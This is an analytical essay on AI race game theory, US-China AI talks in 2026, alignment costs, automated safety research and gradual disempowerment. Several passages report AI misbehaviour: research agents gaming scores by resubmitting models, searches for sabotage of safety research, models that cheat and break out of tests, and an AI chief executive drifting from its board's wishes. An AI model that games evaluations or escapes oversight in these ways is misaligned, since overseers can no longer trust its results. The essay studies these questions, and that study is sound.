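Roussel and colleagues call the four outcomes Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. In Subversion, the leader can pause because it will probably win anyway. The follower has only a 10% chance of winning if it pauses too, but a 33% chance if it races.

Both states are more willing to pause when they fear catastrophe more or when the prize is smaller. For evenly matched states, the range in which trust could prevent a race falls from 1.6–8.9 to 0.8–5.9 when the prize, $W$, is cut from 1 to 0.7. Greater uncertainty also lowers this range, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances. Roussel and colleagues associate close contests with racing, but by their formulas this range is also widest in a close contest.

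### How much rests on the 15%

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about that bad. (Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, calls the 15% a survey median, which it isn't.)

The model uses the same number to set the risk of racing and to determine how much speed racing brings. Lowering the risk to 5% therefore also cuts the speed gained to a third, and evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once $C$ reaches 2.9, compared with 1.6 before. This comparison understates how sensitive the result is to the risk alone. If racing brings as much speed as before but carries a 5% risk, $C$ has to reach 6.8 for the pause to hold, and with a 1% risk it has to reach 38.

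Somebody who thinks of the catastrophe as human extinction may well put it above 38, but a government that expects a very bad accident might not. So the main conclusion, that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, doesn't depend on the 15%, but the claim that a moratorium might soon be in the interest of actual governments depends heavily on how they see the risk.

The model also assumes that the "moratorium" is a temporary pause that solves the safety problem. If both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, but with no risk. A permanent ban would have different payoffs, and a pause in which researchers learned nothing would only postpone the danger.

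Limiting the model to two players also makes cooperation easier. In the even contest with $C$ at 3, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to do so. If there were five rivals, the payoffs stayed the same and a single racer could spoil the pause, the state would have to be 86% sure that each rival would pause. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder, as in Armstrong's model. They defend the two-player limit by pointing to how concentrated computing power and talent are, which is a reasonable defence for now. They also acknowledge that a state isn't really one player, since a president facing an election may not choose what is best for the country over twenty years.

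Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety the same year. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation is a reason to check the paper's optimistic reading of events against what governments have done since, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

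### What kind of dilemma, and how big a prize

The payoff table for Roussel's model contains both the prisoner's dilemma that many advocates of racing assume and the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see. The rows for $C = 1$ and $C = 3$ differ only in how bad the catastrophe is. Much of the dispute is therefore about facts and beliefs, and two governments could disagree about which game they are playing. If one thinks $C$ is 1 and the other thinks it is 3, the first will race, and so will the second if it realises this. Inspections wouldn't help until the first government changed its mind or faced a penalty.

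In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, the prize for winning is smaller, which means a lower $W$ in Roussel's model. When $W$ is halved, the point at which evenly matched states can sustain a pause falls from 1.6 to 0.3.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) gives some of the reasons for doubt. A country might have the best model while its rival has more robots, factories and energy. Even if an AI can design better drones, building them still takes minerals, engineers and supply chains. A lead may also disappear within a month. Bauschard accepts that a specific gap could be dangerous, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the other side can't detect or recover from, and thinks the United States should keep up its defences. But he objects that people who warn of a Chinese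 "lead" rarely say what it would allow China to do.

This argument for restraint fits poorly with Katzke and Futerman's, which relies partly on the danger that a rival would attack to prevent a decisive advantage. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, states have less reason both to race and to attack a rival. But leaders may still act if they wrongly expect a decisive advantage. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

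### Washington and Beijing in 2026

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Sinha points out that this puts the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement. At the end of the month, Trump added that there would be a winner and a loser and "you're probably not going to have a second place" (IANS).

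Before hosting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments nevertheless agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, announced the same two measures in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept calling it AI.

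The incident channel could help limit an accident that has already started. But a government has to learn of the accident, which took even OpenAI days in the Hugging Face case, and then choose to call. Existing lines between the two countries have also failed when relations were bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

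The dialogue was due to continue in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement is still a spoken assurance about how armies use AI and does not limit what either country builds.

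China officially supports human control of AI and opposes American restrictions. At the White House, Xi said that AI development must stay "always under human control". In Shenzhen, he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's foreign ministry published in October 2023, also called for human control and opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The state-run Global Times treated Amodei's September essay as an example of such practices, describing it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, in a passage quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

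Xi has therefore endorsed the aim of keeping AI under control without accepting any particular limit on Chinese development. Trump has accepted talks but not a slowdown. Each leader could probably sign an agreement on narrow dangers without contradicting what he has said.

Countries other than the United States and China have less influence. The British politician Andy Burnham has called for a global pact on AI, which would include governments that a deal between Washington and Beijing would exclude. Sinha worries about how such a deal would affect India, which he ranks third, because every tool for slowing China would also slow India.

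### Amodei's four levels

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps, the last of which is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He sets out four levels of agreement, from most to least feasible. The descriptions below follow the Los Angeles Times.

| Level | What states would agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons, but no AI agreement adds to it |
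| 2 | Test models before release for cyber and biological risks, possibly through a global standards body | The United States expects to exchange testing methods with China |
| 3 | Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement | No agreement |
| 4 | Substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or pause it | Trump opposes slowing down, and Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable |

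The order follows how much each side would give up. Neither government gains much from letting AI users make pathogens, so each would give up little by banning it. Both would give up a great deal in a full pause if they expect AI to bring wealth and military power. Amodei argues that the speed limit is more worthwhile than it seems, because slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. That seems right if both sides slow down together, but a side that slows down alone may lose the race.

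An agreement can be easy to sign but very hard to verify. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for about two decades. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would need at least some way to test the models. The first level therefore depends partly on the second, and according to Sinha, nobody has built the measuring tool needed for the third.

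Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that a slowdown was possible in theory but that the coordination it required was "highly unrealistic" at present. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more hopeful at Davos, where he called cooperation on safety standards between countries such as the United States and China "vitally needed". They may not disagree much, because Hassabis was talking about something close to the second level and Wachter about something closer to the fourth.

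### Whether the leader could slow down alone

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down even if China does not, but only by as much as they are ahead. Suppose the United States has an eight-month lead and halves its speed while China does not slow down. China then gains half a month every month and catches up after 16 months, which is much longer than Anthropic's six-week delay.

*America First*, a newsletter post, goes further and discusses whether the United States could pace AI by itself, since it is the only country that can produce a frontier model. Whether this would work depends on how China makes progress. If Chinese developers learn a good deal from the outputs of American models, slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, and the 16 months would lengthen. If Chinese developers have their own ideas and enough chips, the 16 months wouldn't lengthen by much. A government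 also can't be sure how big its lead is when the other side may be keeping its best models secret.

### Chip controls and cooperation

The most advanced AI chips come from a few companies in the United States and allied countries, and American export controls restrict their sale to China. Amodei wants to keep these controls. In January he compared selling the chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In his November essay, he calls for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and in a footnote he welcomes the incident hotline.

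If the controls preserve the American lead, they give American companies more room to slow down. Some evidence suggests that they work. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

Sinha calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document" because it assumes that the follower will keep racing and tries to stop it from catching up. He objects that in Roussel's model Subversion ends when the follower's fear of catastrophe rises, and cutting its chip supply doesn't raise that fear. The formulas support him, and they also show that a bigger gap makes the follower keep racing up to a slightly higher value of $C$. That value is 3.7 when the leader has a 90% chance of winning and 4.1 when the leader has a 99% chance.

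But the same formulas also support Amodei's position. A follower that races is less dangerous when it is further behind, because it is less likely to win. If the leader pauses, the chance of catastrophe is 5% in the first case and 0.65% in the second, compared with 15% when both race. A moderate lead, however, can prevent a pause. With $C$ at 2, evenly matched states could agree to pause, but both race when the leader has a 75% chance of winning. A government that tightens controls to increase safety therefore has to be fairly confident that it will gain a commanding lead before the other side retaliates, and the model leaves out retaliation.

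China could retaliate against American chip controls. A new American rule on chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. The presidents still promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account of the meeting. The dispute hasn't stopped the talks, but it gives both sides a more urgent subject to argue about.

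The language around the controls may itself make cooperation harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci says it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against shared threats, though he admits the study didn't cover leaders. He thinks the controls may be justified but would put more emphasis on what both countries stand to lose.

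The United States might also use export controls as leverage, offering more chips in return for inspections of where they go and what they train. By January 2026 the Trump administration had relaxed some restrictions, partly in response to lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, but it defended the sales as a way to spread American technology rather than trading them for inspections.

### What made the ozone and missile treaties possible

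The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. It phased out CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. American government estimates from the time help explain its success. They put the long-run benefits to the United States at about \$3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, and the costs at \$21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained about \$1.4 trillion by cutting its own use, so it had no reason to wait for others.

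For AI, this condition holds only in part. A developer that avoids an accident also protects its own country, but a government that expects the winner to take everything thinks it would lose a great deal by acting alone. The ozone treaty was also easier because DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could develop and sell substitutes that did nearly the same job. There is no equally good substitute for a frontier model that a developer holds back.

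Other parts of the Protocol are easier to copy. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined. Richer members set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer ones pay for the change. A treaty on AI could similarly reserve advanced chips for members and share the benefits of safe models with countries that had agreed not to build their own. China already faces chip restrictions, so a threat to impose them is weaker than it would have been, although an offer to lift them might be a stronger incentive.

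Scientists could also check compliance with the Protocol by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after China cracked down. Air measurements could not expose a secret AI training run in this way.

Amodei prefers the comparison with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles while each kept its deterrent. This is closer to AI in one respect, because the two countries were military rivals who didn't trust each other. In 1972 they froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

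The 1972 SALT I agreement limited the number of missile launchers but not how many warheads each missile carried, and both sides went on to add many more warheads. A limit on AI chips could likewise push developers to get better results from the same hardware.

SALT also came after the Soviet Union had caught up. Each side could destroy the other even after a first strike, so a few hundred more missiles would have changed little, and a freeze didn't condemn either side to defeat. That fits Roussel's model, in which trust is enough under the widest range of conditions when states are evenly matched. Amodei's proposal is harder to achieve because China would have to accept a speed limit while it was behind and the United States was working to keep it there. China might agree if it were afraid enough of losing control of AI, or if it got something valuable in return. The most obvious offer is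 access to chips, which Amodei wants to withhold.

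## How far a technical breakthrough would remove the need for coordination

If the safest way to build AI were also the cheapest, companies would use it without a treaty, and China and the United States would have much less to negotiate about. The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to pay the costs of safety, through persuasion or coordination, and reducing those costs through research.

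### When developers need no persuading

A company will pay for a precaution up to its own expected saving from fewer accidents, and more if the precaution also improves the product. Write $k$ for the safety cost, $r$ for the reduction in the chance of an accident, $L$ for the company's own loss if the accident happens, and $g$ for any extra profit from a better product. The company needs no outside pressure when

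$$k < rL + g.$$

Developers have adopted at least one alignment method that takes little extra computing and makes models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed instructions much better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that, for the largest model, this stage used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training, and that it did more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. The paper warns that developers might not adopt an alignment technique with large drawbacks, and presents RLHF as a technique with small ones.

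*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made small models worse at standard language tests, while larger models did as well as before or better. The researchers saw little reason to deploy a model without RLHF. Other developers evidently agreed, because it became a normal part of making a chatbot without any law requiring it.

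RLHF has sometimes made models less capable. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found a substantial loss of performance, which grew as the model got better at pleasing human judges. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after the training gave the best compromise between performance and human approval. The problem has returned with models that reason at length before answering. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies in which safety training weakened reasoning, and others in which training on reasoning weakened safety. Researchers are still looking for methods that weaken models less. One, described in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adds synthetic text to a model's early training data. It needs no new algorithm and seems to have only a marginal effect on the model's general abilities.

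The bigger weakness in the RLHF example is that customers were mostly paying for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness, and found that making a model helpful often conflicted with making it harmless. It was much easier to get a model to cause harm if its training had rewarded only helpfulness. InstructGPT also produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to, because it followed instructions better. So RLHF is good evidence that companies will fix faults that annoy their customers. It is weaker evidence that they will pay to protect anyone else, since $g$ may be small or even negative for a safeguard that makes the model refuse a paying customer.

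### When there is nothing to adopt

The opposite objection is that coordination can't make anyone safe if nobody knows how to align advanced AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the alignment of superintelligence as unsolved. If every developer signed a treaty tomorrow promising to use the best available method, they might all use one that doesn't work. On this view, the most that an agreement can do is buy time. (An agreement never to build superintelligence would need no method, but it would have to last indefinitely and would give up whatever benefits a safe superintelligence could bring.)

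How useful a delay is depends on how fast safety research is progressing. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a method that works. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would add about one percentage point to their chance of finding it before the next model arrives, while a five-year pause would give them a 41% chance. If the yearly chance is 1%, a five-year pause would give them a 5% chance. Researchers would also be limited to existing models during the delay, and some failures may appear only in more capable ones.

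Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in his newsletter Import AI in June 2026 that the field needs better alignment techniques before anyone can be confident about recursive self-improvement. A pause could give researchers time to develop them, but somebody would have to decide when they were good enough. Passing every test wouldn't be sufficient, since, as OpenAI cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

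Bowkis and colleagues explain why it is hard to decide whether to trust a superintelligence. Researchers can't put a suspect system in charge of something important to see whether it behaves. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge what the results imply and combine many results that may share the same mistake.

Suppose a developer first thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe become 1,024 to 1, and the developer can be 99.9% sure. If all ten depend so heavily on one doubtful assumption that they amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. A developer who treated those ten papers as independent would be badly overconfident, even if every paper were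 correct about its own result.

One suggestion is to practise judging an AI's research on projects whose outcome is already known. Researchers could give an AI a finished project that it hasn't seen, ask people to judge the AI's conclusions with various kinds of help, and check which kind leads them to the right answer. A pause in development would be more useful if the developers agreed beforehand to run such experiments and said what results would persuade them to resume.

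### Why the two conditions multiply

The two objections are about different conditions, and safety through a new method requires both. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safe method will exist in time, and a 30% chance that everyone who needs it will adopt it if it does. The chance of success is

$$0.5 \times 0.3 = 15\%.$$

| | Method exists | Everyone adopts it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 30% | 15% |
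| Much better research | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Much better coordination | 50% | 90% | 45% |

Improving coordination helps more here partly because the chance of adoption has further to rise, 60 points instead of 40. But it would also help more if the two increases were equal, because the chance of success is the product of the two chances, and an increase in the smaller one is multiplied by the larger. Ten extra points on the chance of adoption add 5 points to the chance of success, because they help in the 50% of cases where a method exists. Ten extra points on the chance of a method add only 3, because they help only in the 30% of cases where everyone would use it.

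The best use of money also depends on what it costs to raise each probability by a percentage point. With these numbers, research is still the better buy if a point costs less than 60% as much there as it does in adoption. For somebody who thinks a method is only 10% likely and adoption 60% likely, a point from research is worth six times as much as a point of adoption.

The calculation leaves out cases where nobody finds a method and everyone refrains from building the dangerous system. If there were a 10% chance that everyone held back when no method existed, this coordination would raise the starting chance of a safe outcome from 15% to 20%.

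It also treats the chance that a method exists and the chance that it is adopted as separate, but research can change both. The 30% chance of adoption might be an average over two possibilities. Say there is a 25% chance that the method will be cheap, with adoption 90% likely, and a 75% chance that it will be expensive, with adoption 10% likely. If researchers raised the chance of a cheap method from 25% to 75%, overall adoption would rise to 70%. The chance of success would more than double, from 15% to 35%, without any new agreement and without making it more likely that a method exists. This is probably the best argument for leaving most of the problem to engineers.

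Partial progress on alignment can increase the need for coordination, a danger Krueger calls a "ditch". A developer has little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't very useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes worth a lot of money well before anyone can trust it with something important. An assistant that follows instructions 99% of the time might sell very well and still be far too unreliable to run a power grid. RLHF fits this pattern fairly well, since it helped make language models useful enough to sell to the public but left the harder alignment problems unsolved.

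### AI agents as safety researchers

AI might raise the chance of finding a method by doing much of the research itself. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith considers this an especially important use of AI labour and examines how it could go wrong. By August 2026 there was some evidence that automated research works for one kind of problem.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents try to reduce faults in small open-weight models. Each team worked on one fault, such as deception, revealing private information, or sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents saw their scores but not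 the test questions. They shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The agents reduced all ten faults they worked on. Their best methods did better than the untrained models on tests hidden from the agents, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about \$4 an hour each, while the researchers were paid \$150.

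The agents had an unfair advantage in this comparison. People had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' lower cost is still impressive. In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

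If this continues, the burden of fixing a known, measurable fault could become very small. But the agents needed a good measure. When they had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't carry over to other tests. They also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the approach would work for faults nobody has learned to measure, or that the improvements would survive a lot of further training.

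Choosing what to study is harder to score than reducing a known fault. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models make this choice, using 92 pairs of safety research proposals. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. The benchmark includes only pairs whose ratings clearly differed. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would score 77%.

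With so few pairs, each model's score could easily be off by ten points, so even Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies it did worse than chance on the other 18. The human ratings are also an imperfect guide to good research. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

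*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness outside safety research when it compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on research available in 2025, with what people published in 2026. The models often picked the same tasks and general methods as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approach. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI thought the AI ones were less likely to succeed.

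Poor judgment is more dangerous when people can't spot it, and Bowkis and colleagues expect spotting it to get harder. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. This argument applies even if no AI is sabotaging the research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for sabotage of safety research in four frontier models and found no confirmed cases. That is reassuring about sabotage, but it doesn't show that people would catch unintentional mistakes.

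Automation also speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research could fall behind, because capability experiments usually give clear answers sooner. If AI made safety research five times faster and capability research ten times faster, safety researchers would get more done each month, but by the time a given capability arrived they would have done half as much as they would have without AI. Slowing capability research would still take coordination, or at least a leading developer willing to give up some of its lead.

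### If every system obeyed its owner

Even if the research succeeded completely and every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, some owners would want to commit crimes. A test that AISI described on 1 December gives an idea of what an obedient model could do for them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, experts spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network for the test, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in just over five hours without human help.

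Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* puts the cost at about \$50 and reports that the model succeeded in all 12 full attempts. The network had no human defenders, OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and a technical error gave the model more access than AISI had intended. A real company with a good security team would be a harder target, but AISI thinks open-weight models may have comparable abilities in 2027. Making models more obedient wouldn't stop people from using them for attacks. Safeguards that people can't remove would help, as would defences that improve faster than the attacks.

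Obedient AI wouldn't stop owners from competing with one another either. Its advice can solve a problem caused by ignorance or mistrust, but it can't remove a real conflict of interest. Suppose two developers in the prisoner's dilemma each ask a perfectly honest AI adviser what would best serve their interests. With the payoffs used earlier, the right answer is to rush. The advisers could be more useful in an assurance game, where they might design inspections or point out that both sides would gain from an agreement. They could also correct a government that underestimated the danger.

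Third, people could gradually lose influence without anyone attacking them. Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues named this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. They argued that companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them do so.

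### Critch and Christiano

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario like this in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt AI to help managers make decisions, and then let it make the decisions. Those that keep people in charge fall behind. The automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, too fast for governments to follow, while people enjoy plentiful, cheap goods. By the time everyone realises the companies aren't protecting human interests, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the land, water and air people need to survive.

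Critch told several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate. He called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. Fixing one company's AI wouldn't stop the process, since another company could take its place. He therefore wanted more research on how companies, countries and their AI systems could bargain with one another and agree to reduce the pressure.

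Christiano replied that the story seemed to depend on AI that wasn't aligned. If a company's AI really worked for its shareholders, it would warn them that they were about to lose everything. It would also put as much effort into securing food and oxygen as into building factories. Competition might force the company to produce a lot, but that doesn't explain why the proceeds stop going to people.

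Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that regularly consults its company's board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to consult it less. The AI warns that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none wants its own company to be the only slow one. Critch considers such an AI highly, though imperfectly, aligned. Christiano considers it plainly misaligned, because alignment research is meant to prevent an AI from keeping its owners happy for now while moving further from what they want.

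Part of this disagreement is over a word, and part is over the factual question of how much more slowly a company grows if it stays under human control. Suppose its rivals grow by 30% a year. If human control slows its growth by half a percentage point, after ten years it will be 96% of the size of a rival that started at the same size. If control slows its growth by ten points, it will be only 45% of the size. Christiano expects the slowdown to be very small once alignment is solved. In his example, somebody who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99% loses about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which makes his point slightly stronger.) Critch thinks small early advantages could add up before any regulator noticed them.

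Carl Shulman doubted that the most powerful governments would let a race to the bottom end in human extinction. He argued that leaders with honest AI advisers would know they were heading for their own deaths, and that these governments are few enough to reach a bargain and strong enough to impose it on their companies. Critch still put the chance of that outcome this century at 10% or more. Shulman's argument is persuasive about a danger that the advisers can clearly foresee, but less so about a slow loss of influence in which no single step looks fatal.

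Critch accepted that cheaper alignment would make the boards' choice less tempting, and said that solving the problem would take skill at both alignment and cooperation. Christiano accepted that better cooperation would help with almost any danger. They disagreed mainly about what an extra researcher should work on. Critch thought that person would do more good working on cooperation, because he expected companies to pay for much of the alignment work to get products that follow instructions. Christiano thought alignment was still the easiest place to make progress.

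The record since then gives each of them some support. Companies have paid for a lot of alignment research, as Critch expected, but the work is far from finished, because their models still cheat and break out of tests. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (Critch, 2024) goes further than his earlier view, arguing that no technical field, including alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. RLHF, for example, made models more helpful but also more harmful in the wrong hands. Still, a safety method that cost almost nothing and that customers couldn't remove would eliminate much of the need for an agreement.
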